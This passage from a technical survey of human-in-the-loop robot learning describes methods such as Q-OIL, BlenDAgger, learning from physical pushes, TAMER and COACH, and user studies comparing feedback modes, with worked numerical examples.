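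These simulated experts decided when to intervene using a separate estimate of how good each action was, so they could judge actions much better than they could walk. RLIF's guarantee also depends on this separation between judgement and skill, and RLIF did worse with less accurate estimates. A real person's judgement and skill may be closer together. Still, when a human operator supervised a real arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes and succeeded in every test. One risk is that any action the owner allows earns the maximum reward of 0, so if she never intervenes when the arm stands still, it can earn that maximum by doing nothing.

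*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which makes the fewest assumptions about the takeover. It puts the owner's ten steps into the replay buffer along with the arm's own and uses the task reward to learn which were useful. The critic learns to assign her rescue a high value if it leads to success, and the arm doesn't have to copy it otherwise. When the reward comes only on success, though, the critic can take a long time to learn that a rescue forty steps earlier was worthwhile.

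By 2026, these methods had become the standard baselines. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method, which shapes the critic around the actions people choose, with HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL on five real manipulation tasks.

### Q-OIL: a bonus for takeovers

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, treat a takeover as a hint about where to explore. They had watched people supervise robots and found that their takeovers were often useful but rarely ideal. Their algorithm therefore gives human steps a small extra reward and lets the task reward correct any bad habits later:

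1. The system keeps two stores. One holds every step, with its state, action, task reward, bonus and next state. The other holds only the states and actions from takeovers. A few demonstrations can go into both at the start.
2. The policy acts, and the person may take over. Each step she controls gets a bonus b, and every other step gets a bonus of 0. In the main experiments, b was 0.025.
3. The task critic, Q_task, learns from the task reward alone. Its target for each step is r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′). Here r is the task reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current policy would choose there, and γ is a discount just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
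4. The optimistic critic, Q_opt, adds the bonus but takes its view of the future from the task critic. Its target is r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′).
5. The policy shifts towards actions that Q_opt scores highly, with a weak pull towards copying the person. It minimises −E[Q_opt(s, a)] − λ · E[log π(a | s)]. The first average runs over all stored states with the policy's own actions, and the second over the person's actions during takeovers. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and λ is about 0.1.
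6. The system repeats steps 2 to 5.

A numerical example shows the purpose of the second critic. Suppose that placing the cup on the shelf gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. If the arm approaches cleanly and needs 20 more steps, the approach is worth 0.99²⁰ = 0.82. If it tilts the cup, the owner takes ten steps to right it, which delays the reward to step 30, so the tilt is worth 0.99³⁰ = 0.74. The arm should therefore approach cleanly.

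Suppose each of the owner's ten steps now earns a bonus of 0.025, and a single critic adds up all the rewards that follow the tilt. Once the policy has learned to imitate her rescue, the critic's value for the tilt rises by up to 0.24, to as much as 0.98. The arm then chooses to tilt the cup because tilting leads to the steps that earn bonuses.

With two critics, this can't happen directly. The tilt's score stays at 0.74 because the tilt gets no bonus itself and Q_task doesn't count later bonuses. The score for the owner's first movement to right the cup rises from 0.75 to 0.77. The arm becomes more likely to right a tilted cup but no more likely to tilt one. In simulation, Q-OIL succeeded about equally often with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew.

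Teegavarapu and colleagues say the bonus fades by itself because takeovers become rarer as the robot improves. This is true in the long run, but old takeovers stay in the store and only their share of it shrinks. In one of their experiments, the person controlled 18% of all training steps, so the bonus was probably still affecting the policy when training ended.

The researchers tested the method with simulated supervisors and with real people. Four participants supervised simulated robots on two tasks with each of six methods, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the other methods, while RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn in the time allowed. On a real arm that put a pen in a bowl, unbuttoned a shirt and inserted a peg, the researchers report success rates 10–50% higher than with other methods and almost 30% less human effort. One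 person supervised all of the real-arm training, and each test had only 10 to 20 attempts, so these margins could change with another supervisor.

HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL when the simulated experts made no mistakes, and Q-OIL's lead was largest when the experts were weakest. Someone with a skilled operator and a task that is easy to demonstrate may therefore gain little from Q-OIL, which requires a reward signal that HG-DAgger does not need.

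### Sharing the controls

*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mixes the person's actions with the policy's instead of switching between them. When the person intervenes, the robot carries out (1 − α) times the person's action plus α times the policy's action, and the policy later trains on the mixture. If α is 0, this is the same as HG-DAgger.

The system calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation. It considers how similar the two actions are, how familiar the current state is from training, and how hard the person is pushing. Similarity and familiarity each go through the same function,

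f(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (w − M − 0.5))),

where w is the similarity or familiarity and M is the strength of her push, from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two results gives the target for α. If similarity and familiarity are both 0.9 and she pushes gently, with M = 0.2, the target is 0.78 and the policy keeps most of the control. If she pushes hard, with M = 0.8, it drops almost to 0. The system then averages the target with the previous α so that control doesn't jump.

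Two of the researchers supplied interventions for five tasks. After five rounds of training, the robot scooped almonds into a bag in 50% of attempts with BlenDAgger and 15% with HG-DAgger, and put a can in a cupboard in 70% with BlenDAgger and 40% with HG-DAgger. The gains were smaller on two hard simulated tasks. On a simple one, both methods levelled off at about 90% success.

This seems to conflict with Kelly and colleagues, who blamed shared control for poor labels. But DAgger randomly switches control between the expert and the robot, so it can override her at any moment, while BlenDAgger yields when she pushes. In one simulated task, the robot came close to following her command after 0.20 seconds under BlenDAgger, compared with 0.15 seconds under HG-DAgger. With α fixed at 0.5, it took 1.15 seconds, though even this produced better policies than HG-DAgger. A robot arm in a kitchen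 can also tolerate longer delays than a car on a road.

The researchers then recruited 15 people and analysed data from 14, excluding one who reported the highest level of robotics experience. Each participant worked on one of the two real tasks and tried both methods, making five attempts with each combination of method and starting policy. Successful attempts were faster with BlenDAgger, with a Bayes factor of 13, meaning that the data were 13 times as likely if the methods differed as if they didn't. Participants also intervened for fewer steps with BlenDAgger. The workload results were inconclusive, and some evidence suggested that the two methods felt equally smooth.

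Policies trained on the participants' BlenDAgger data improved on both tasks and beat HG-DAgger in three of four comparisons. On the almond task, training on the participants' HG-DAgger data reduced full success to zero. BlenDAgger's gains were smaller than with the researchers' own data. This gap may reflect the input device as well as skill, because the researchers used a virtual-reality controller on these tasks, while the participants used a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers in three dimensions.

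### Devices for demonstrating

*How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared those two devices with moving the arm by hand, and is one of the few studies to also compare the policies trained on the resulting demonstrations. One demonstrator recorded 100 attempts with each device on each of three tasks: opening a drawer, turning over a glass and pressing a sanitiser pump. Moving the arm by hand gave the best policies for the drawer and the glass but did poorly on the pump.

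When a person moves a robot's arm by hand, the system records the positions but not the commands that would produce them. To recover the commands, someone has to reset the scene and let the robot replay the movement. This works in free space, but the first replay failed when the robot's hand reached the pump, because repeating the positions didn't repeat the force. The researchers added a correction and replayed the movement again, which doubled the replay time and made the recorded actions jerky.

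Li and colleagues also asked 12 students, half of them experienced in training robot policies, to try all three devices. The students needed less practice to feel ready to move the arm by hand than to use either remote device. They found moving the arm by hand less frustrating and less mentally demanding, but the most physically demanding. Most preferred this method for getting the robot to do a particular task, but most would choose a remote device for collecting a large dataset.

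As a compromise, the researchers combined a few demonstrations by hand with more from the VR controller. This raised success by 20% on average over data from a single device. The gain is less certain on the glass task, where 100 mixed demonstrations gave 75% success and 100 by hand gave 70%, a difference of one success in 20 test attempts.

Vanc and colleagues added hand gestures in their 2026 study. A participant closed a hand to take hold of the robot remotely, moved it, and opened the hand to let go. Eight people taught the robot three tasks by hand, with a joystick and with gestures. The robot then replayed each recording in the conditions where it was made, so the figures in the table measure the quality of the demonstrations rather than that of a learned policy.

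| Task | Moving the arm by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 88% | 99% | 93% |
| Measuring with a probe | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Wrapping a cable | 58% | 53% | 49% |

The differences in replay success are modest for a study of eight people, but the differences in time are much larger. Wrapping the cable took about 24 seconds by hand and more than a minute with either alternative. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the mental demand at 1.7 for moving the arm by hand, 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures. The joystick required the least physical effort and did best on the peg, which mostly needed movement straight down. All participants found moving the arm by hand easiest, but two said they would rather use gestures in future.

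Moving the robot's arm by hand suits a small set of precise demonstrations if the task needs little force and people can safely reach the robot. A remote device is better for large datasets. Another option is a leader arm, a second arm that a person moves while the robot copies it. The person can feel the joints' limits, and the system records commands directly, so nobody has to replay the demonstrations.

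### Takeovers for pretrained robot models

Many recent robot systems start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Pretraining on data from many tasks gives it broad abilities, but it can still fail at the difficult part of a particular job. Training on takeovers can improve it on that part without thousands of new demonstrations.

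Teegavarapu and colleagues tried this with a two-armed robot. They first trained a VLA on 25 demonstrations of each task and then froze it. A small second network learned to adjust its movements, using

executed action = VLA action + η · adjustment,

where η limits the size of the adjustment. The VLA plans 32 actions at a time, and the small network revises them in groups of 8 with fresh camera images. The robot's leader arms mirrored its movements, so the supervisor could take hold of them at any moment. Q-OIL then trained the small network, with a bonus for each step under her control.

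One task was to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. The robot succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts after Q-OIL training, and in none after the same training without the bonus. The supervisor took over 17 times during training with the bonus and 36 times during training without it. The second task was to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. The robot succeeded in seven of ten attempts with the bonus and three of ten without, a difference that could be due to chance. On both tasks, both kinds of training improved the early part, such as picking up the bottle. The bonus made the most difference in the hard part, such as stretching the pocket open.

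In other systems, the person shares control with the VLA. Smith and colleagues describe a 2025 system in which a person steers the robot's arm while a policy controls the fingers, which makes demonstrations easier to give. Hand-in-the-Loop, a 2026 system, adds the person's wrist movements to the robot's own during a correction, which is a simpler form of blending than BlenDAgger's.

Because the VLA is frozen, training on takeovers can't damage what it already does well, but everything learned from them stays in the small network. Learning to stretch open a backpack's pocket therefore doesn't make the VLA any better at handling other bags.

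## Training an agent from corrections, ratings, guidance and fallback

An agent can copy the actions in a demonstration or takeover. A brief push on the arm, a thumbs-down or a click on an eraser button gives it no actions to copy, so the system needs a rule for turning each of these into a change in behaviour. Some rules change the reward, which the agent then uses to plan, while others change the policy directly.

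### Learning from a push

Most robots that people can safely push treat the push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common approach, the arm behaves as if a spring tied it to its planned path. It gives way when pushed and returns when released, so someone who wants the robot to carry a cup lower has to hold the arm down for the whole movement. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy et al., 2017) argues that people usually push on purpose, because the robot's reward is wrong. When pushed, the robot in this paper changes its reward during the movement and uses the new reward to finish the task.

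The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a movement such as the cup's distance from the table. The designer supplies the features and the robot learns the weights. At each moment when the person pushes:

1. The robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. The bent path is ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U, where ξ_R is the planned path, U is the push at that moment, A sets the shape of the bend and μ its size.
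2. It adds up each feature along both paths, which gives the totals Φ(ξ_H) and Φ(ξ_R).
3. It moves the weights θ by the difference: θ_new = θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)), where α is a step size.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows that.

Suppose the two features are closeness to the table and uprightness, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the arm also has a fixed preference for short paths. The weights are 0.2 for closeness and 0.5 for uprightness. The planned path scores 0.3 for closeness and 0.9 for uprightness. The owner's push changes the path, raising closeness to 0.7 and leaving uprightness at 0.9. With α = 0.5, the closeness weight rises by 0.5 × 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the uprightness weight stays at 0.5. The arm now plans a lower path and keeps to it after she lets go.

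The update comes from the same exponential formula that Jeon and colleagues use for choices. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that a person's push probably leads to a path with a high reward, minus a penalty for her effort. After some approximations, the robot has to find the weights that maximise

θ · D − |θ − θ₀|² / (2α),

where D is the total feature difference over all pushes so far and θ₀ is the starting weights. The first term favours weights under which her paths beat the robot's, and the second keeps the weights near where they started. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + αD, which is the update in step 3 added up over every push. The effort penalty drops out because it doesn't depend on θ.

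The robot could instead adopt the bent path without learning weights. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods in a simulation where the arm had to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The robot that learned weights avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections, and the one that only bent its path needed more. Learned weights also apply elsewhere in the task, so an arm that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to the next.

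Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, who each corrected an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants pushed less hard and for less time than they did with impedance control, and the arm came closer to the desired path. On a 7-point scale where higher meant less effort, they gave the learning robot 5.1 and the impedance-controlled robot 1.25. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into another mode". The conditions were favourable, because the researchers chose the goal, gave the robot the relevant feature and left it only one weight to learn.

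### Clumsy pushes

A robot arm has many joints, and few people can push it down without also twisting it. Suppose the owner's push lowers the cup but tilts it, so that the bent path scores 0.7 for closeness and 0.6 for uprightness. The difference is now 0.4 and −0.3, and the weights become 0.4 and 0.35. The arm has learned to carry the cup lower, as she wanted, but also to put less weight on avoiding spills. She then has to push again to correct the change she didn't intend.

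In 2018, Bajcsy, Losey and their co-workers proposed fixing this by updating only the weight on the feature that changed most. In this example, that feature is closeness, so the weights become 0.4 and 0.5, as if her push had changed only closeness. The person can still correct several features, but only one at a time. The rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had changed closeness by 0.2 and uprightness by −0.3, the arm would have lowered the weight on uprightness and left the weight on closeness unchanged.

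A simulated clumsy person had to correct the arm at an average of 5.24 moments when it updated every feature together, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The results were more mixed with twelve real participants. When the arm started with the wrong weights for both height and tilt, updating one at a time produced better final weights. When only the height weight was wrong, this method protected the tilt weight but learned the height weight less well. In both tasks, the arm made fewer updates in the wrong direction with one-at-a-time updating, and participants reported less need to undo things, though they knew which method they were using. Losey and colleagues found no significant difference in how hard or how long people pushed. One-at-a-time updating therefore looks most useful when several weights are wrong.

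Both versions treat each push as separate evidence, which can mislead the robot when one correction takes several pushes. An owner steering the cup around a lamp may push left and then forward, and the first push alone suggests a preference for the left side of the table. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this by having the robot learn from connected pushes together.

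Missing features are harder to handle. If the owner pushes the arm away from a sleeping cat and the robot has no feature for cats, it will instead adjust the weight of some other feature that the push changed. One safeguard is to check how well any combination of the known features explains the push, and to learn little from the push if none does.

### Ratings as a target and ratings as a comment

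Treating ratings as ordinary reward and having the agent maximise the total tends to backfire, because people praise progress as well as results. A robot arm that is praised for lifting a cup can get more praise by putting it down and lifting it again. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to avoid this problem.

TAMER, the older method, trains a model to predict what rating the person would give each action in each state. The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't add up future praise, so it has no incentive to return to earlier states to collect more. Ignoring future praise makes sense if the person already considers an action's consequences when rating it. TAMER also assumes that the person's rating of an action doesn't depend on how well the agent currently performs.

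MacGlashan and colleagues dropped that assumption in their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). They read a rating as a comment on whether the action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. In reinforcement learning this quantity is called the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected future reward under the current policy. COACH puts the person's rating f in the place of the advantage and changes the policy's parameters by α · f · ∇ log π(a | s). The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise makes it more likely, criticism makes it less likely and a rating of zero changes nothing.

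TAMER and COACH respond differently when praise fades. Suppose that carrying the cup upright is worth 10, carrying it slightly tilted is worth 7, and carrying it badly tilted is worth 0. Early on, the arm's behaviour is worth 5 on average, so an owner who rates each carry by its advantage over that average gives the upright carry 5 and the slight tilt 2. Later the average reaches 9, and the upright carry gets only 1. TAMER's prediction for the upright carry then falls towards 1. If the arm hasn't tried the slight tilt lately, TAMER still predicts 2 for it, so the arm switches to the slight tilt once the upright prediction drops below 2. COACH treats the 1 as mild praise and makes the upright carry slightly more likely. If the arm tries the slight tilt again, the owner rates it −2, and COACH makes it less likely.

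MacGlashan and colleagues studied how people rate behavior by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. The dog behaved badly, passably or well for two rounds, then passably in the third. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The average rating for the first step of the third round was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

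People therefore praised or criticized the same step depending on the dog's record, which contradicts TAMER's assumption. But the ratings don't closely match the advantage either. A dog that carries on as before has an advantage of about zero, yet the passable dog received clear criticism. People seem to compare an agent with both its past behavior and what they want from it.

Ratings also arrive late, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the robot could make 6 to 24 decisions before a rating arrived. COACH applies each rating to the decision made a fixed number of steps earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the decisions before that one. TAMER divides each rating among recent decisions according to how likely each decision is to have prompted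 it.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that their basic update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if ratings follow the advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with three kinds of rating, including advantage. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three. This matters in practice because a designer can't know in advance which kind a new owner will give. (The name COACH also belongs to a different algorithm, described in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019), which predicts the person's feedback to decide how far each signal should move the policy.)

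### One network for several kinds of input

Mehta and Losey turn every input into a comparison between two paths, so they don't need a separate rule for each mode. Their network, which also needs no list of features, gives each path a score. The exponential formula for choices, with β = 1, converts two scores into P, the probability that path x is better than path y. Training minimises −log P over all the comparisons. If x scores 0.5 more than y, P is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Widening the gap to 2 raises P to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13, so training pushes the better path's score up and the other's down.

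Demonstrations, corrections and preferences differ only in what the system compares. It compares a demonstration with slightly distorted copies of that demonstration. It compares a correction with distorted copies and with the stretch of the robot's path that the person replaced. For a preference, it compares only the two attempts the person ranked, because the better one may still be poor. After each input, the system retrains three scoring networks and calculates the path with the highest total score, without trial and error.

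The robot also uses the three networks to choose what to ask. It looks for two paths where each network confidently predicts which is better but the predictions differ, because either answer will contradict at least one network.

In simulation, the robot learned more from two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences than from six inputs of only one or two of these kinds. Timing may be part of the reason. Versions with corrections but no preferences also did fairly well, which Mehta and Losey attribute to the person seeing the robot's latest attempt before each correction. Demonstrations, by contrast, are all given at the start.

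Fifteen people, in three groups of five, then taught a robot arm to carry a cup near the table, keep its distance from the person, or scoop and pour. Each participant taught one task with four methods and gave six inputs per method. The unified method clearly beat all three alternatives at keeping its distance. On the other two tasks it beat two of them, but not a version of behavioural cloning. Participants thought the unified method learned best, but they did not significantly prefer it to cloning for future use, and they did not report liking the variety of inputs more. Two of the alternatives took over 15 minutes from first lesson to finished behaviour, while the unified method and cloning took about 10. This difference may have affected the ratings.

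The network is more flexible than feature-based methods, but a designer who can list everything the owner might care about should use a feature-based method. Mehta and Losey compared the network with two such methods, one of which uses nearly the same update as Bajcsy and colleagues' method. After 20 simulated inputs, both feature-based methods kept a cup upright better than the network if they had all the relevant features. With one feature missing, the network did better on that task, and with no features supplied, it did better on all three tasks tested.

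### Guidance, negative marks and fallback in one update

The minigolf robot of Beierling and colleagues learns from people's ratings without a list of features or a network that predicts scores. It describes a stroke by 96 numbers, 16 for each of six joints. Its policy varies these numbers randomly around an average stroke, following a bell-shaped distribution. The PIBB algorithm (policy improvement with black box) moves the average towards the strokes people liked.

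Participants could like either stroke in a pair, both or neither. A liked stroke gets a reward R of 100 and the others get −100. PIBB converts each reward into a normalised value,

R′ = −10 × (1 − (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)),

so the best stroke always gets 0 and the worst −10. Each stroke's share in the new average is proportional to exp(R′).

If three strokes have rewards of 100, 100 and −100, and we ignore how rewards fade over time, their normalised values are 0, 0 and −10. The exponentials of these values are 1, 1 and 0.00005, which give shares of about 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The next average stroke therefore lies halfway between the two good ones.

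Marking the first stroke as guidance raises its reward to 150. The range is now 250, so the second stroke's value drops to −10 × (1 − 200/250) = −2. Since exp(−2) is 0.14, the shares become 0.88, 0.12 and 0. The arm now mostly copies the marked stroke, although the participant has given no new feedback on the second one.

Fading strengthens this. Older rewards normally shrink by a tenth at each update, but a guidance mark halves them. If the other two strokes are older, their rewards become 50 and −50, and the marked stroke's share rises to 0.99. (The pseudocode in the published article applies the halving to the guidance strokes themselves, but the article's text and an earlier version by Beierling and colleagues apply it to the others, which fits the stated purpose.)

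A negative mark lowers a stroke's reward to −150 and multiplies its normalised value by 1.3. In the first example, marking the third stroke changes its value from −10 to −13, which has little effect because its share of the average was already almost zero. The mark matters more when no stroke has gone well, e.g. if all three earned −100, marking one as bad leaves the other two each contributing half of the average. PIBB only averages strokes, so a mark can remove a stroke from the average but can't push the arm in the opposite direction. A participant who clicks the eraser on a stroke that went too far left may expect the next one to go further right, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

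The factor of 1.3 also applies to guidance, but it can't have the effect the researchers intended because normalised values are never above zero. Multiplying one by 1.3 either lowers it or leaves it at zero. Guidance has extra influence because its reward is higher and everything else fades faster.

Loading a fallback makes the saved stroke the new average and deletes all earlier feedback. If the robot kept that feedback, the arm would quickly drift back towards the behaviour the participant had just discarded. Suppose four strokes that she liked before loading still have rewards of 81, and one new variation on the saved stroke, which she also likes, has a reward of 100. If the worst reward is −100, each old stroke has a value of −0.95 and an exponential of 0.39, so together the old strokes would make up about 61% of the next average. Deleting the feedback removes her negative marks too,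 so the robot may repeat strokes she has already rejected. A demonstration also replaces the average and deletes earlier feedback, for the same reason.

### Corrections in words

A spoken or typed correction such as "keep the cup lower" names the feature to change, so it avoids the accidental tilt that a clumsy push can cause. But it doesn't specify how much to change the feature. As with any relative correction, a robot with feature weights could raise the weight on that feature by a fixed step and wait for the next remark. For a request outside the feature list, such as "put it down more quietly", a language model could try to find a related quantity that the robot does measure, such as its speed on contact.

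Robots built on vision-language-action models already take written instructions, which gives people another way to guide them with words. In a two-level design, an upper model chooses a short instruction based on the scene, such as "move the cup to the shelf", and a lower model turns it into movement. If the owner says "go round the lamp first", her words can replace the upper model's instruction at once, but the upper model doesn't learn from the replacement alone.

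To make the change last, the system can store the scene with her instruction and later train the upper model to choose that instruction in similar scenes. This applies DAgger's idea to language instructions. The method works only if the lower model can already carry out the instruction, since telling an arm to loosen its grip doesn't teach it how.

The system can also save her words as a written rule and give it to the upper model whenever it seems relevant. The rule takes effect without training, and she can read, edit or delete it. But the robot may fail to retrieve the rule or may apply it too widely. For example, by "not on the shelf" she could mean this evening or always. The robot can ask her before it saves anything, but that interrupts her once more.

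## Which ways people choose when several are on offer

Most studies that compare ways of teaching a robot arm, such as pushes, ratings, marks and demonstrations, don't show which ones people would choose. The researchers tell participants what to use. Vanc and colleagues, for example, had every participant use all three of their teaching methods. The participants' answers show which method felt easiest, but a person may ignore an easy method when another is available. The minigolf experiment by Beierling and colleagues is one of the few in which people had many methods available and could use any of them at any time.

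### Teaching a robot minigolf

The researchers recruited 33 German speakers on a university campus, none of whom had used the robot or its learning algorithm before. The robot arm had to putt a ball into a hole in one stroke without the ball touching the edge of the playing field. For every participant, the arm started with the same rough forward swing, learned from one deliberately poor demonstration. Participants then watched 40 pairs of strokes and responded to each pair on a screen.

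Fifteen people could only state preferences, by clicking a heart beside either stroke, both or neither. The other 18 could also use six other modes: guidance, negative marks, fallbacks, demonstrations by hand, and separate sliders for exploration and speed. The researchers gave both groups the hearts because people in an earlier cup-and-ball study had found it easier to compare two attempts than to give consistent numerical scores. They explained what each control did, but not how the algorithm used it.

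People with all the modes got a median of 26.5 hits in 80 strokes, compared with 5 for people with preferences only. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person with all the modes would beat one with preferences only about 84% of the time. Results varied widely among the people with all the modes (standard deviation 15.6 hits). Their first hit came after 17.6 strokes on average, compared with 34.6 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Average satisfaction was 4.17 out of 5 with all the modes and 3.31 with preferences only.

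The table shows how people used the extra modes. The usability scores come from the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The last column gives the correlation with hits, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. For the two sliders, the correlation is between hits and how high people set the slider.

| Mode | People who used it, out of 16 | Share of all uses | Usability | Usual rank | Correlation with hits |
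|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 9 | 17.8% | 79 | First or second | −0.03 |
| Speed | 15 | 12.4% | 80 | Often first, otherwise spread out | 0.24 |
| Negative mark | 15 | 22.5% | 74 | Second to fourth | −0.07 |
| Saving a fallback | 14 | 17.0% | 73 (with loading) | Mixed, from first to fifth (with loading) | 0.01 |
| Loading a fallback | 8 | 3.5% | as above | as above | −0.01 |
| Exploration | 13 | 26.1% | 69 | Fourth or fifth | −0.21 |
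| Demonstration | 4, of whom 2 finished | 0.7% | Not scored | Not ranked | Not reported |

The article uses "corrections" to mean negative marks, so its high figure for them doesn't mean that people showed the arm better strokes. Only two people completed a demonstration, although the button for it was in the middle of the screen and the researchers had explained it beforehand.

The user counts are out of 16 because the published percentages, such as 93.75% and 56.25%, correspond to whole numbers of people out of 16 but not out of 18. The effect size for hits fits groups of 15 and 16, while the one for satisfaction fits groups of 16 and 18. The article gives no reason for the different group sizes. Some analyses may be missing records, which would matter little for a difference as large as the one in hits but more for the weak correlations.

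A rough count from the shares gives a total of 595 uses, or about 37 per person over 40 pairs, so people added slightly less than one extra signal per pair. Guidance had fewer users than most of the other modes, but on this count those nine people used it heavily, about 12 times each. The exploration slider's users moved it equally often. Nearly everyone used negative marks, about nine times each.

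### Where the extra hits came from

Beierling and colleagues conclude that combining modes improves learning. Their experiment shows that this set of controls helped, but not that combining them was the reason, because some of the controls could have produced the gain without the others.

The speed slider is the most obvious explanation. A soft putt can't reach the hole however straight it is, and only the people with all the modes could make the arm swing faster. The slider acted on the finished stroke, and the algorithm did not learn speed. Someone with only the hearts could see that the ball was stopping short, but had to wait for random variation to produce a harder stroke. A group with only preferences and the speed slider would have tested this explanation. If that group had also reached about 26 hits, the other five modes would have added little.

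The exploration slider gave a similar advantage. The arm varies its strokes less and less as training goes on, whether or not it has found the hole. People with the slider could keep the variation high until the first success and then reduce it, while people without it could not control it. Both sliders adjust how the arm moves and searches, without indicating which strokes were good, so the gain may come as much from better settings as from richer teaching.

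The correlations also don't show whether the slider or the negative marks affected performance. Hits went with higher speed and lower exploration, but both relationships were weak, and a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The arm also improved with practice while exploration shrank, which would produce some correlation even if the slider did nothing. The direction of cause is unclear for negative marks, because people have more reason to mark a stroke after a miss.

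People liked guidance best, and its users most often credited it with getting the arm to the goal efficiently. Yet its use had no measurable relationship with hits. Beierling and colleagues suggest that its effect came too late to be detected, because a marked stroke influences later strokes, while the analysis compared uses and hits within the same try. They also suspect that people gave guidance credit for strokes that had already succeeded.

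Participants didn't know that saving a fallback also counted as guidance. On the rough count above, they saved about 101 strokes and marked about 106 as guidance, so up to half of the guidance the algorithm received may appear in the data as saving. An analysis that separates the two can't measure the effect of guidance, which is another reason to treat its benefit as unknown.

Satisfaction is also hard to interpret, because people whose arm hits the hole more often have more reason to be satisfied. Beierling and colleagues suggest in an earlier version of the article that success improved people's opinion of the system. The extra controls don't seem to have overwhelmed anyone, since participants mostly disagreed that the individual modes were needlessly complex. But they rated each mode separately, and the researchers did not measure the mental load of having all the modes at once.

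People's free choices also fell well short of the best available strategy. The researchers could teach the task in fewer than 20 strokes by giving demonstrations, using guidance to mark strokes that got closer to the ball, and reducing exploration only after a hit. They also saved good strokes and consistently marked bad ones. Most participants skipped the demonstrations, and nearly half never used guidance.

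### Instructions after errors, ratings after successes

The minigolf results show little about what people had just seen when they chose a particular control. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* by showing every participant the same six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm preparing a salad. In two, the arm correctly poured lettuce or tomatoes into a bowl. In the other four, it poured from an empty cup, failed to close its gripper on the tomatoes, spilled onion outside the bowl, or added dishwasher pods to the salad.

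Thirty-two people recruited online had to choose one of two modes for each video of a robot arm. They could rate the arm as good or bad, or pick an instruction from a list: move forward, backward, left or right, open or close the gripper, or "none". They marked the part of the video each answer referred to, and could give up to five answers per video, all in the same mode. Another 30 people typed whatever they wanted instead.

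People with the forced choice tended to rate the successes and give instructions after the errors, and the evidence for this difference was very strong (Bayes factor of about 7,900). They also spent longer on the errors and marked shorter parts of the video, especially for errors they considered serious. The people who typed freely wrote more after errors too, but didn't take measurably longer.

Praising a robot arm when it succeeds and telling it what to do when it fails is a sensible way to teach. If the arm has poured the lettuce correctly, nothing needs to change, so "good" is enough. If it has failed to grip a cup, "close gripper" identifies the mistake and how to fix it, while "bad" doesn't indicate which movement was wrong.

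The dishwasher pods were an exception. Participants rated this error the most serious of the four, at 4.3 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor), yet they pressed "bad" more often for it than for any other error. Seriousness alone therefore did not determine whether people gave instructions. One participant, who otherwise liked to give clear instructions, said this mistake was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". Some others gave instructions that directed the arm to a cup with the right ingredient.

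The choice depended on which mode could express what the person thought the robot lacked, not just on how bad the error was. Commands like "left" or "open gripper" can't tell the arm that detergent isn't food. Steering the arm to the lettuce would fix this salad, but the arm would be just as likely to add pods to the next one. "Bad" is vague, but it applies to the right mistake. People who typed freely could state the problem directly, as one did by writing, "Dishwasher pods do not belong in this salad."

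If someone who usually gives instructions says "bad" instead, a robot could use the "meta-choice" in Jeon and colleagues' model to infer that probably none of the listed movements would solve the problem. It could then ask about the ingredient instead of trying a different path.

A weakness of free text is that many people only reported the error, such as the robot missing the bowl and spilling the onions, without saying how to avoid it. Others combined several modes in one message. One participant praised the robot's approach and corrected its grip, writing, "You were in the right spot, but you have to clamp onto the cup." The forced choice didn't allow this because all the answers for a video had to be of the same kind. A few people encouraged the robot after it failed, so a system that treated their words as ratings would count a failed grip as a success.

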